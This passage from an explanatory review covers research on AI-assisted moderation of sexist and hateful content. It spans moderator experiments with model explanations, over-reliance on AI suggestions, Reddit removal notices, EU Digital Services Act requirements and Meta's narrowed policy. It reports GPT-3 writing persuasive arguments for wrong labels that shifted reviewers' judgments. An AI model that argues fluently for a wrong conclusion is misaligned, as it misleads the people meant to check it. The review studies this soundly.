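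*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) collects explanations in a format suited to checking. After the model makes a decision, it is prompted again to name the part of the post that triggered the decision, state the rule and copy the relevant words exactly from the policy. Software can instantly check whether the quotation appears in the policy, and a person can judge whether it fits the post. If a model flagged "Women are voting in record numbers" and quoted a rule against demeaning women, a reviewer would easily see that the rule didn't apply.

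Borderline posts are harder because a fluent argument for the wrong label may persuade the moderator checking it. A moderator who forms an opinion before reading the model's reason would be less likely to be swayed, but would also save less time.

A reviewer who correctly checks every reason the model gives can still miss unequal treatment. Suppose 100 posts about women and 100 about men break the same rule, and the model flags 60 of the first group and 90 of the second. All 150 reasons could be correct, but the reviewer would have no explanations to check for the 50 posts the model missed. To find the gap, the platform would have to test the model on posts that differ only in whom they target, and repeat the test whenever the model or the policy changes.

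## Experiments on whether explanations help moderators

According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), explanations are mainly meant to help moderators make "faster, more accurate, and more consistent judgments". An explanation can have one of these effects without the others, but experiments have usually measured only one or two. Most experiments have also used crowdworkers, who are easier to recruit than professional moderators but don't know a platform's rules.

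### Professional moderators at Snapchat

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, recruited 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat. Each judged whether 2,400 posts broke the platform's rules, with 800 posts in each of three conditions:

- the post alone;
- the post with the text of the rule it had supposedly broken;
- the post with tagged spans, which are coloured phrases with a legend that names the role of each.

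For "immigrants are parasites", the rule text would be a general paragraph on dehumanising speech. The tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. Unlike the shaded words from LIME or SHAP, these tags show how the phrases combine to break the rule.

The researchers varied the order of the conditions and rotated the posts between them. These are the results compared with seeing the post alone, along with the moderators' answers to a survey afterwards:

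| | Rule text | Tagged spans |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators who became faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators with no clear change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators who became slower | 7 | 3 |
| Moderators who always used the explanation | 2 | 15 |
| Moderators who preferred this condition | 2 | 21 |

The moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post, so the tags saved 7.4% of their time and would save about 370 hours over a million posts. The rule text had no detectable effect (p = .94, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 94% of the time). Given the margin of error, it probably saved no more than about 0.6 seconds per post.

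The time saved could be different for another team. The statistical analysis allowed for differences in moderators' normal speeds but assumed that the tags changed everyone's time by the same amount, even though three moderators slowed down. All three had seen the tags in their first round, when they were still getting used to the posts. About half the moderators said the posts differed from the ones they usually review.

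Neither kind of explanation measurably changed moderators' accuracy. When they saw only the post, individual moderators agreed with the dataset's labels on 73% to 92% of posts. Those labels came from crowdworkers, so some of the moderators' apparent mistakes may have been correct.

The rule text probably didn't help because these moderators already knew the rules. Twenty of them looked at it only when in doubt, and three ignored it. New moderators might benefit more.

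The result bears on EDOS, which Calabrese and colleagues cite as an example of the classification that produces such general explanations. Kirk and colleagues expected type labels to speed moderators up, but telling an experienced moderator that the flower sentence is a "backhanded compliment" may save no time. However, the experiment used whole policy rules, so its result may not apply to two-word labels, which are quicker to read.

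### Mostly accurate explanations of mostly hateful posts

People, not a model, wrote the explanations in the Snapchat experiment, and the researchers introduced errors to imitate a fairly accurate system. In each condition, 80% of the posts broke the rules and had a correct explanation, 10% broke them but had a wrong explanation, and 10% were acceptable but had an explanation of why they supposedly broke the rules.

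At the time, the best published model for producing such tags had an F1 of 53%. The researchers did not use it because, with so many wrong explanations, they could not have measured how much correct ones help. The 7.4% is therefore an estimate of the time good tags could save. With a worse model, moderators might spend the saved time checking the tags, or stop looking at them. Some moderators complained about the errors even at 80% accuracy.

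One of the wrong explanations was for a post in which a woman rejects an insult: "Women like me are scum? Shut up". The original tags marked "Shut up" as disagreement with the insult. The researchers deleted that tag and left the ones for "women" and "are scum", which made her reply look like an attack on women. Classifiers often mistake counterspeech for an attack in the same way.

The moderators were about as accurate on acceptable posts with misleading tags as on those without tags. This is encouraging, but 90% of the posts in the experiment broke the rules, and a real queue could contain many more acceptable ones. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores and found that, on average, 38% were offensive but did not attack a protected group. A moderator who trusted the system too much would make far more mistakes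 on a queue of such tweets than on the one at Snapchat.

### Tags produced by a model

*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) tested model-generated tags. Intent tags marked phrases that expressed, for example, a threat or derogation, and group tags marked mentions of a social group. GPT-4o tagged a set of posts, and the researchers trained a smaller model to produce similar tags. They then asked 100 crowdworkers to decide whether posts were hate speech.

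| What people saw | Accuracy | Average time per post |
|---|---|---|
| No tags | 67% | 27 seconds |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33 seconds |
| Intent tags in random places | 66% | 38 seconds |
| Group tags | 68% | 34 seconds |

Random tags didn't improve accuracy, so the gain from real intent tags came from what they marked, not just from coloured text on the screen. Marking the group made little difference, which is unsurprising because readers can already see that a post mentions women.

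In this experiment tags made people more accurate but slower, whereas at Snapchat they made people faster but no more accurate. Professionals who already know the rules may use tags to find the relevant phrase, while crowdworkers may use them to work out what counts as hate speech. Only the people who saw tags had to rate how helpful they were, which may also account for some of the extra time.

Carvallo and colleagues used only posts on which at least four of five senior moderators had agreed, so their results provide little evidence about contested posts, where a tag might simply persuade people to adopt the model's view.

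Crowdworkers in another condition saw how confident the classifier was. On average, they rated its real confidence levels 3.08 out of 5 and random ones 3.12, which suggests that they couldn't tell the two apart.

### The psychological burden on reviewers

Reading hate speech all day can harm moderators, and explanations might reduce or increase that harm. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this on 283 crowdworkers, about half of them Asian. Each reviewed 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hatred of Asian people during the Covid pandemic, but only six were hateful.

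One group saw no explanation, and another saw the words LIME had highlighted. A third saw a counterfactual, a version of the post edited slightly so that the classifier no longer flags it. The researchers wrote the counterfactuals themselves because language models produced poor ones.

Participants rated six negative feelings before and after the task, giving a total score between 6 and 30. The total rose by 3.4 points without explanations and by 1.7 points with highlighted words. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people could look at the highlighted words without taking in the whole tweet. If so, highlighting may reduce distress by encouraging people to read less carefully, which would be risky for counterspeech.

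With counterfactuals, the total rose by 4.1 points for Asian participants and 1.7 for the others. Asian participants also finished the tweets faster, in an average of 257 seconds compared with 349 for the others. The researchers warn that a platform could save money by giving hateful posts to moderators from the group under attack, who would suffer more from reading them. The same concern could apply to women who review sexist posts, but the researchers did not test this and mention misogyny only as a subject for future work.

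Counterfactuals also appeared to increase agreement with negative statements about China and other Asian countries. This measure is weak because it counted increases in agreement but ignored decreases, so people who answered inconsistently would seem to have become more prejudiced. Also, one of the three statements was that the Chinese Communist Party uses cameras to spy on innocent people, which someone could believe without being prejudiced against Asians.

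The accuracy results are also hard to interpret. Participants were right 47.6% of the time with highlighted words and 46.5% with counterfactuals, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had chosen the tweets the classifier was least certain about, and these were apparently hard for people too. The gap between the two averages is too small to match the effect size in the paper, so at least one of the three figures is probably wrong.

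The study compared three conditions and two groups of people on five measures, which allows about 30 comparisons. One or two of these would be statistically significant by chance. The difference in discomfort between Asian and other participants was only just significant (p = .045), so the finding needs replicating.

*HateBuffer* (2025) describes software meant to protect moderators more directly by modifying hateful text before they read it, for example by paraphrasing the offensive parts. This would help little with implicit sexism, which has no offensive wording to soften.

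### How GPT-3's explanations changed people's minds

A language model can argue for either label. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would believe such arguments. They took 100 tweets from HateXplain, half of which the original annotators had disagreed about. They told GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to explain why each tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was not, so at least one explanation for each tweet argued for the wrong label.

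The researchers recruited 2,400 American crowdworkers. Different people rated each tweet's hatefulness from 1 to 5 with no explanation, one explanation or both. These are the average ratings with GPT-3's short explanations:

| Explanation | Tweets officially not hateful | Tweets officially hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
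| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

Wrong explanations changed people's ratings. One tweet told readers to ban the Nazis before worrying about the writer's own tweets. GPT-3 wrongly argued that the tweet was hateful because it played down Nazi ideology. Three people who saw no explanation rated the tweet 2, 2 and 4. Three others who read GPT-3's argument rated it 4, 1 and 4, so the majority changed from "not hateful" to "hateful".

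Wang and colleagues report that explanations could lead people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority of three people who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three others who saw none. On contested tweets, the two groups would often disagree even if explanations had no effect. If a third of people would call a tweet hateful, two separate groups of three would reach different majorities 38% of the time. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence that the explanations changed people's minds.

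Showing both explanations brought the averages back almost exactly to where they had been without any, but with the short explanations, many individual tweets still received a different majority label. Fewer did with longer, step-by-step explanations, but a pair of these averaged 173 words. At 240 words a minute, reading a pair would take 43 seconds, more than twice as long as the Snapchat moderators spent on a whole post. Of 300 people given these pairs, 69 didn't scroll to the end.

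A platform could instead use very short explanations and also explain why a post may be acceptable. *BiasX* (2023) describes a system that might label a profane complaint about the weather as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

Models newer than GPT-3 have also changed people's judgments. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found answers to common-sense questions. Arguments from language models shifted these ratings both up and down, even though people could have relied on everyday knowledge.

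### When the model is wrong

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes it from trust, which is a willingness to rely on the system. A moderator might say they distrust a model but still accept most of its suggestions because they are in a hurry.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) measured over-reliance on AI among 450 crowdworkers in Germany, who reported illegal posts on an imitation social network and had to choose the law that each post broke. One group had no AI help, another saw one suggested law with a reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws. In both groups with AI help, the AI favoured the right law for one post and a wrong law for another.

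| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several laws | 82.0% | 74.0% |

Which design is better depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right 80% of the time, these figures imply an overall accuracy of 78.6% with one suggestion and 80.4% with arguments on both sides. One suggestion is better only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. That threshold is approximate because the difference between the designs when the AI was right could be due to chance.

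Wrong suggestions did the most harm when they were close to the correct answer, such as a law against inciting crime instead of the one against hate speech. Labels for types of sexism can be wrong in the same way, because derogation and animosity are easy to confuse.

When the AI was right, people who saw arguments on both sides took a median of 236 seconds, compared with 204 for those who saw one suggestion. Seeing both sides also did not make people choose milder penalties. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, 92% of people who saw both sides chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance. The accuracy figures leave out the group without AI help, so they don't show whether a wrong suggestion was worse than none.

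Explanations can sometimes help people accept a model's correct answers and catch its mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When people saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. When they also saw explanations from a language model, they agreed with 89.2% of the correct answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, which still left over half of the mistakes uncorrected.

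A careful reader can find a faulty step in the explanation of an LSAT answer because the answer should follow logically from the text of the question. Faulty steps are harder to find in an argument about whether a compliment demeans women. The results in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) are consistent with this. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Similarly, a moderator might catch the mistake when a model flags a sentence but describes the insult in it as a quotation.

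In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), 124 people judged the political leaning of news articles. AI explanations made them more confident and more consistent, but also drew them towards GPT-4's answers when these differed from the official labels. Some of those answers may have been right, because the official labels described the publisher and not the individual article. Still, greater consistency isn't always an improvement, because moderators can also be consistent by all accepting the same wrong suggestion.

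Even suggestions without explanations can have this effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label the themes in recorded community conversations. Those who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them and felt more confident, but were no faster. The model scored higher when graded against their labels than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions.

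A platform that measures its classifier's accuracy by how often moderators agree with it could overestimate that accuracy, because seeing the model's output may sway their decisions. If the platform also trains the next version on those decisions, the new model may learn the old one's errors. To avoid this, the platform could have moderators judge a random sample of posts without seeing the model's output.

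### Trust, and evidence on sexism

None of these experiments shows that explanations make professional moderators trust a classifier more. The Snapchat survey asked which condition moderators preferred, and people can prefer coloured tags because they save time. *When AI moderates online content* reports an experiment in which 676 ordinary users, not moderators, said they trusted AI to moderate content as much as they trusted humans.

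The evidence on sexism consists mainly of ratings, such as those experts gave Claude's explanations in *Beyond Binary Classification*. In *Demystifying Hateful Content* (2025), people rated a model's interpretations of 150 hateful memes, a third of them from a dataset on misogyny. Most interpretations scored above 3 out of 5 on measures including how well they helped people recognise hate. All the memes were hateful, so the study couldn't test whether a convincing interpretation would lead someone to condemn a harmless meme.

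The Snapchat posts included some about women, but Calabrese and colleagues report no separate results for them. Like other highlighting, their tags would work less well for implicit sexism. The moderators said that slang, unfamiliar words and missing cultural context most often left them unsure in their normal work. For such posts, the researchers suggest adding a free-text explanation to the tags, which they expect would make moderators more accurate but not faster. They did not test this combination, and the experiments on over-reliance suggest it would help only if the added text was usually right.

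## Telling users why a post was removed: Reddit and European law

Moderators read an explanation before they decide whether to remove a post, while the user who wrote it reads one afterwards to learn which rule it broke or to challenge the decision. On Reddit, each community chooses whether to give users an explanation. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, describe how Reddit did not automatically notify users when volunteer moderators removed their posts. Many never noticed, because they could still see the posts on their own profiles. Moderators who wanted to explain a removal could comment under the post, send a private message or attach a short tag, and could have AutoModerator do this for them.

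Many Reddit communities don't explain why they remove posts. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, collected about two million posts from r/politics and r/technology, which each have millions of members, and found no removal explanations in either.

### What Reddit users do after an explanation

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* and found that users who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of another removal later. Explanations from people had no significant advantage over explanations from bots. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha reported that users who received explanations also posted less afterwards, so the drop in removals could partly reflect people giving up on a community instead of learning its rules.

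Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 users about a removal within hours of the post. Only 24% agreed that the removal was fair, and 60% disagreed. In their written answers, 37% complained that they didn't understand the reason. About 42% hadn't known about the removal until the researchers contacted them.

About 40% of the respondents had received an explanation. They rated the removal as fairer than the others did, by roughly one point on a five-point scale based on the reported coefficient, and were slightly more willing to post again, by about a quarter of a point. These gaps may overstate the effect of explanations, because the comparison group included people who had just learned of the removal from the survey invitation. Only 8.2% of the people invited took part, and 81% of those were men.

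Among people who had received an explanation, those who learned something new from it rated the removal as fairer. It made no significant difference whether they thought a bot or a person had written the explanation, or whether it came as a comment, a message or a tag. People who had read the community's rules before posting thought their removal less fair than people who hadn't, while those who found the rules clear thought it fairer. Someone who has read a rule and believes they followed it gains little from a link to the same rule and needs to know how it applies to their post.

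Explanations for removed Reddit posts are usually public, so other users see them too. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha studied users of r/AskReddit and r/science who had commented in a thread where a moderator or bot explained a removal. They matched these bystanders with users who had similar histories but had not commented in such a thread. Over the next six months, the bystanders posted more than their matches, and the share of comments in their activity was about 20 percentage points higher. Moderators removed their posts at about the same rate as before.

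The extra activity may have little to do with the explanations. The bystanders were, by definition, active in June 2022, when the study began tracking them. Their matches only needed to have posted in the previous six months, so some may have already left. The researchers also counted as bystanders people who commented before the explanation appeared and may never have returned to read it.

### Bots and people as messengers

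Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, compared bots with people on a much larger scale, using 11.8 million removal explanations posted on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They used account names to sort the senders into bots, shared "modteam" accounts and personal accounts. For each user, they estimated the probability of withdrawal, meaning that the user posted far less than before, and of resistance, meaning that moderators removed an unusually high share of the user's later posts. Compliance means doing neither:

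compliance = (1 − *P*(withdrawal)) × (1 − *P*(resistance))

A user with a 10% probability of withdrawal and a 5% probability of resistance would have a compliance score of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Average compliance was 0.078 higher after a message from a bot than after one from a modteam account, and 0.045 higher than after one from a personal account. Users were most likely to withdraw after a modteam message. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's message less personally, while a shared modteam account seems to give them no particular person to argue with.

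But the three kinds of account did different work:

| Sender | Explanations | About the user's account | About harmful or illegal content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 10,163,786 | 55% | 0.5% |
| Modteam accounts | 557,065 | 18% | 7.0% |
| Personal accounts | 1,074,185 | 15% | 3.8% |

Most of the bots' messages told users that their account was too new, was unverified or had too little karma, a score based on other users' votes. People can often fix such problems by waiting, after which they count as compliant. The differences between bot and human senders also appeared within each type of violation and were largest for harmful content, so the mix of violations can't fully explain them. Bots and people may still have handled different posts within a category, since a bot can act only on cases it is programmed to handle.

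Everyone in this dataset received an explanation, so the study can compare wordings but can't show whether explaining works better than giving no explanation. Messages that gave causal reasons were associated with less resistance overall, but for harmful content, longer messages were associated with much more resistance. Zhou and colleagues think that a long justification signals how serious the matter is and provokes people. It could equally be that moderators write more to people who have behaved worse. Most users had no later removals, so the results on resistance depend on a small minority.

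Only about 1% of the 11.8 million explanations concerned harmful or illegal content of any kind, which is the more serious limitation for anyone interested in sexism. People who forgot to tag a post correctly will probably accept correction more readily than people who hold sexist beliefs, so the findings may not apply to sexist posts.

### What the Reddit data can't show

None of these studies randomly assigned users to receive explanations. Suppose moderators explain removals to newcomers who have made an honest mistake, 10% of whom break the rules again, but not to trolls, 50% of whom do. Users who received explanations would then have far fewer later removals even if nobody read the explanations. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as a user's past removals, but moderators also respond to things the data don't record, such as whether a post seemed malicious.

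Comparing the same people before and after a removal can also mislead, because someone who breaks a rule in one post out of ten will usually follow it in the next, whatever moderators do. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) addresses this problem in a study of ChangeMyView, a subreddit for debate. In a simple before-and-after comparison, people broke fewer rules after a removal, used less toxic language and took part more. The researchers then made use of the delay that sometimes occurs before moderators act. During the delay, a user has already broken the rule but hasn't yet been corrected, so a change that begins only after the removal is more likely to be due to it. By this stricter test, removal still reduced rule-breaking in the short term, but there was no good evidence that it made people's language less toxic or led them to take part more.

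That study concerns removal itself, with or without a reason. A newer study by Shan and Qiu followed about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits. Alsup (2026) reports in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* that users broke fewer rules after a removal, and improved more when they received an explanation or guidelines. This agrees with the 2019 result but has the same weakness if moderators chose which users received an explanation.

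A platform could settle the question by sending explanations to a random half of the users whose posts it removes. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha point out that experimenting on people without their knowledge raises ethical problems, while telling them may change how they behave. But many communities already give no explanations, so a trial there could give some users a reason without taking anything away from the others.

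### Trust in machine and human moderators

Experiments give only limited support to the worry platforms might have that users will trust a decision less if they learn that a machine made it. In Molina and Sundar's *When AI moderates online content* (2022), participants trusted AI and human moderators equally on average, but their trust in AI varied with their beliefs about machines. It was higher among those who thought of machines as accurate and objective, and lower among those who thought of them as unable to make subjective judgments, which moderating sexist jokes requires.

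Some groups could also give the system feedback on how it classified posts, which raised their trust by giving them a sense of control. The experiment divided participants among 18 combinations of moderator, transparency and decision, with about 38 people in each, so it could have missed modest differences between particular combinations. Participants were also judging decisions about other people's posts, and might have felt differently if their own posts had been removed.

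Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues published a larger experiment in 2023, with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Participants saw either profanity or hate speech removed, with no explanation, a link to the community guidelines or a specific reason. They considered algorithmic moderators more transparent than human ones, especially when there was no explanation. Linking to the guidelines made the outcome seem less fair to participants and reduced their trust, perhaps because a link comes across as a refusal to explain.

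More information doesn't always change people's reactions, however. In 2019, Brunk, Mattern and Riehle tested explanations for a system that automatically moderates online comments. They concluded that users must see such a system as transparent before they will trust it, but that the amount of information it disclosed did not affect whether they accepted it. A company could therefore gain trust with a message that merely seems open, but European law requires more than the appearance of openness.

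### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024. Article 17 requires companies that host users' content to send a "statement of reasons" when they restrict a post because it is illegal or breaks their own terms. The duty covers removals, account suspensions and also demotion, which means showing a post to fewer people. The statement has to include:

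- what the company did and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries;
- the facts it relied on, including whether it acted on a user's report or on its own initiative;
- whether it used automation to find the post or to make the decision;
- the law or the term that the post broke, and why the company thinks so;
- how to challenge the decision.

This information must be clear and as specific as reasonably possible in the circumstances. For most sexist posts, the company will cite its own terms, because a demeaning joke is rarely illegal.

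Article 17 requires a company to disclose that it used automation, but not to reveal a score, a threshold or the words that influenced a classifier. Because the company has to justify the removal under a rule rather than show how its model reached the decision, an explanation could satisfy Article 17 without being faithful in the sense researchers use. Someone who wants a post back mainly needs to show that it didn't break the rule, so the lack of a faithful explanation is a smaller problem than it seems.

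Under Article 20, online platforms must let users appeal free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise appeal decisions, which cannot be solely automated, although the original removal can be. Small companies are exempt from the appeal rules but must still give reasons for removals. Users can also take a dispute to a certified independent body or to court.

The ban on purely automated appeal decisions protects users only if the reviewer thinks independently. A reviewer who reads a language model's argument for the removal and clicks "uphold" has taken part in the decision, but may not have judged the post independently. In the experiments on over-reliance, people often accepted wrong suggestions that came with a reason. Platforms have reversed nearly a third of the decisions that EU users appealed, so reviewers don't approve everything. In October 2025, the European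 Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users support their appeals with explanations or evidence. Without these, a reviewer may have little more information than the system had when it made the original decision.

The Act is less clear about Reddit's volunteers. It defines content moderation as something the provider of a service does. Removals by Reddit's staff and its own automation plainly count, but removals by unpaid moderators enforcing a subreddit's own rules may not. If such removals don't count, the users in the Reddit studies would often have no right to a reason, because volunteers enforce most community rules.

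Sekwenz and colleagues note that fines for breaking the Act can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover for the largest platforms. The first fine, €120 million against X, was partly for the misleading design of its blue checkmarks, not for poor statements of reasons.

### Two statements for one joke

Take the joke about the "smart" car that wouldn't start with the writer's wife in the driver's seat, and suppose that a platform removes it. A minimal statement might read:

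> We removed your post because it goes against our rules on hateful conduct. We may use automated tools to enforce our rules. You can appeal.

The writer can't tell from this which of his posts the platform means, let alone what was wrong with it. "May use" doesn't disclose whether a machine made this decision. A platform that sent only this would probably fall short of Article 17. A more useful statement could read:

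> On 3 November we permanently removed your post about the "smart" car from the whole site. Another user had reported it. An automated system decided that it broke our rules, and no person has reviewed that decision. Rule 4 bans jokes that present people as less capable because of their gender, and your punchline depends on the idea that women are bad drivers. Your account is not affected. You can appeal for free until 3 May, and a person will review your case. You can also go to an independent dispute body or to court.

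The second statement gives the writer a specific claim to dispute. He could reply that the joke was about one bad driver, not women. Kirk and colleagues made a similar distinction when they excluded insults to individual women from EDOS. A reviewer might reject the writer's argument, but both sides would be discussing the same question.

The specific reason also helps to expose mistakes. Suppose a woman had quoted the joke to complain about it. The minimal statement would be the same as before, but she and anyone who read her appeal could see immediately from the words "your punchline" that the system had mistaken a quotation for her own opinion.

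Staff would need a long time to write such a sentence for every removal, but a language model could do it in seconds. Sekwenz and colleagues mention that researchers have already applied language models to statements of reasons. If one model removes the post and another writes the statement, the second can generate a confident reason for a removal that was triggered by a stray word. The statement above reduces this harm because it includes the fact that no person has checked the decision.

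### The public database of statements

Online platforms, apart from small companies, must also send their statements, without personal data, to the European Commission. The Commission has published them in a searchable database since September 2023. Each entry has standard fields for the kind of restriction, the legal or contractual ground, the type of content, and whether the company used automation to detect the post or decide on it. Entries also have room for free text.

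The platform could fill in the standard fields (removal, breach of terms, automated detection, automated decision) identically for both versions of the statement about the car joke. Only the free text could show which version the user received, and a company can paste the same sentence into millions of entries. The database also leaves out the posts, so a reader can see that a platform called something hateful but can't check whether it was.

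Two audits of the database's first months found problems with the entries. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues analysed a sample of 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database had made moderation somewhat more transparent, but that its structure left platforms a great deal of discretion over what they disclosed. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined all 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, and compared them with the companies' own transparency reports. They found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X's was the most inconsistent. Both audits cover a period when the platforms were new to the system, so later entries may be better.

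Since July 2025, the categories have included one for cyber violence against women, which makes threats and harassment easier to count. But one platform could still file a sexist joke under harmful speech and another under a general breach of terms, so the database can't reliably show how much sexism platforms remove or how often they remove it automatically.

### Helping users report illegal posts

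The Act also requires users to give reasons when they report a post as illegal. Article 16 requires platforms to accept such reports, which must include the post's address, the reporter's contact details and a statement of good faith. Reporters must also give a sufficiently substantiated explanation of why the post is illegal, which few people know enough law to write.

In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, each participant saw 12 posts, two of which were illegal under German criminal law. The cases involved banned symbols, incitement to crime, hate speech or drug sales. Participants were misled less by the AI's mistakes when they saw arguments for and against several laws than when they saw a single suggestion.

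Participants also had to explain their choice in writing. Two trained raters scored these explanations on how well they covered the elements of the offence, whether they considered proportionality, how deeply they reasoned, and overall quality. Neither form of AI help made the explanations reliably better than those written without help. A single suggestion did not make them reliably worse either, although the paper's abstract states that it can.

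People who chose a better law did not write a better argument for it. The researchers think this is partly because the reporting form already asked everyone to mark legal elements and evidence, which may have improved the arguments in all three groups. They suggest that an assistant could point out what is missing from a user's explanation without writing it for them. This would keep the report in the user's own words and make platforms less likely to receive thousands of fluent, near-identical complaints.

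None of the four cases was specifically about sexism. For most sexist posts, it would be more useful for an assistant to tell the user that the post is probably legal but may break the platform's rules, and to suggest reporting it on that basis. An assistant that always looks for a matching law could lead people to report offensive jokes as crimes.

### Whether reasons teach evasion

A detailed reason for a removal can help people get around the rule. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha raise this possibility, citing earlier work in which users changed how they wrote to escape moderation, especially when software searched for particular keywords. If a platform tells someone that a slur triggered the removal, they can misspell the slur next time.

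How much a reason helps a user evade a classifier depends on what it reveals. Highlighting the word that raised the classifier's score shows him what to disguise. Telling the man with the "smart" car that his joke presents women as bad drivers doesn't point to a word he can change, but he could still express the idea more subtly instead of dropping it. This is a real risk with sexism, because classifiers already miss many posts that only imply a prejudice, and a subtler joke may escape them too.

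The Reddit data can't show how often users learn to evade a rule instead of following it, because both groups will have fewer posts removed and Zhou and colleagues' measure would count both as compliant. To tell them apart, researchers would need people to judge whether the later posts were still sexist without knowing which users had received an explanation.

The Digital Services Act lets companies keep some details of their moderation systems secret. They don't have to send statements of reasons for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, since these could help spammers avoid detection. In other cases, a statement need only be as specific as is reasonably possible, so a company can name the rule and explain how the post broke it without revealing its thresholds or word lists.

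Vague reasons for removal are a weak defence against people trying to evade a filter. They can post several versions of the same insult and see which ones stay up, much as researchers test a classifier by changing one word at a time. A user who made an honest mistake is unlikely to do this, and loses the most when a platform gives no reason.

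## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with language models

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, is replacing many of its human reviewers with language models. Fourteen months before announcing this plan, it narrowed its rules on hate speech. A sexist post may therefore stay up because the rules allow it, or because a model misread it and nobody was available to correct the mistake.

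### What people may now say about women

Meta rewrote its hate speech policy on 7 January 2025 and renamed it "Hateful Conduct". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would drop restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) compared the two versions for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. The new version dropped a ban on describing women as "household objects or property". It also allowed users to argue for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs.

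The policy still bans attacks on people because of their sex or gender identity, but it covers fewer kinds of attack. These are some simple remarks checked against the old and current text of Meta's *Hateful Conduct*:

| Remark | Before January 2025 | Current rules |
|---|---|---|
| "Women are property" | Banned | No longer listed |
| "Men are superior to women" | Banned | No longer listed |
| "I hate women" | Banned | No longer listed |
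| "Women shouldn't be police officers" | Banned | Allowed |
| "Women shouldn't be accountants" | Banned | Banned |
| "Women are stupid" | Banned | Banned |

Meta's policy may still ban a remark that it no longer lists. Schneider says users may now call a group filthy, but the current policy still bans insults about "dirtiness". According to the policy's introduction, Meta also removes expressions of contempt, which could cover "I hate women", but the detailed list below it mentions only expressions suggesting that a group makes people sick. A reviewer or language model applying the policy text has to decide which passage to follow.

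Another new clause allows users to allege "mental illness or abnormality" on the basis of gender or sexual orientation. Meta justifies this by pointing to political and religious debate about transgender and gay people, but the wording also seems to cover a claim that women are mentally ill.

All six remarks in the table would probably count as sexist in EDOS, so a classifier that reproduced the EDOS labels perfectly would remove posts that Meta has chosen to allow. EXIST differs even more from Meta's policy because it counts attacks on feminism as sexist, while Meta's policy protects people and generally not ideas. The sentence about delicate flowers probably broke neither version of the rules, since it doesn't exclude anyone or openly insult them.

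### Fewer removals, fewer mistakes

Meta also began to rely more on users' reports to find less severe violations, while continuing to search for illegal and high-severity content itself, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Facebook took action on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in that quarter, the lowest figure since 2018. Narrower rules, less searching and a real fall in hateful content could each have lowered this number.

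Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved, while violating content remained about as common as before in most areas. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, argues that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. If a platform removes 1,000 posts and is wrong about 20% of them, it makes 200 mistakes. If it removes only 500 posts and is still wrong about 20%, it makes 100 mistakes, even though each removal is as likely to be wrong as before.

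The finding that violating content remained about as common also offers limited reassurance. If a post calling women property no longer breaks a rule, such posts can become more common without being counted as violations.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) acknowledges that changes to reduce mistakes had increased the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, and that the company had since taken steps to limit the increase. A platform makes the same trade-off when it raises a classifier's threshold.

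### From contractors to language models

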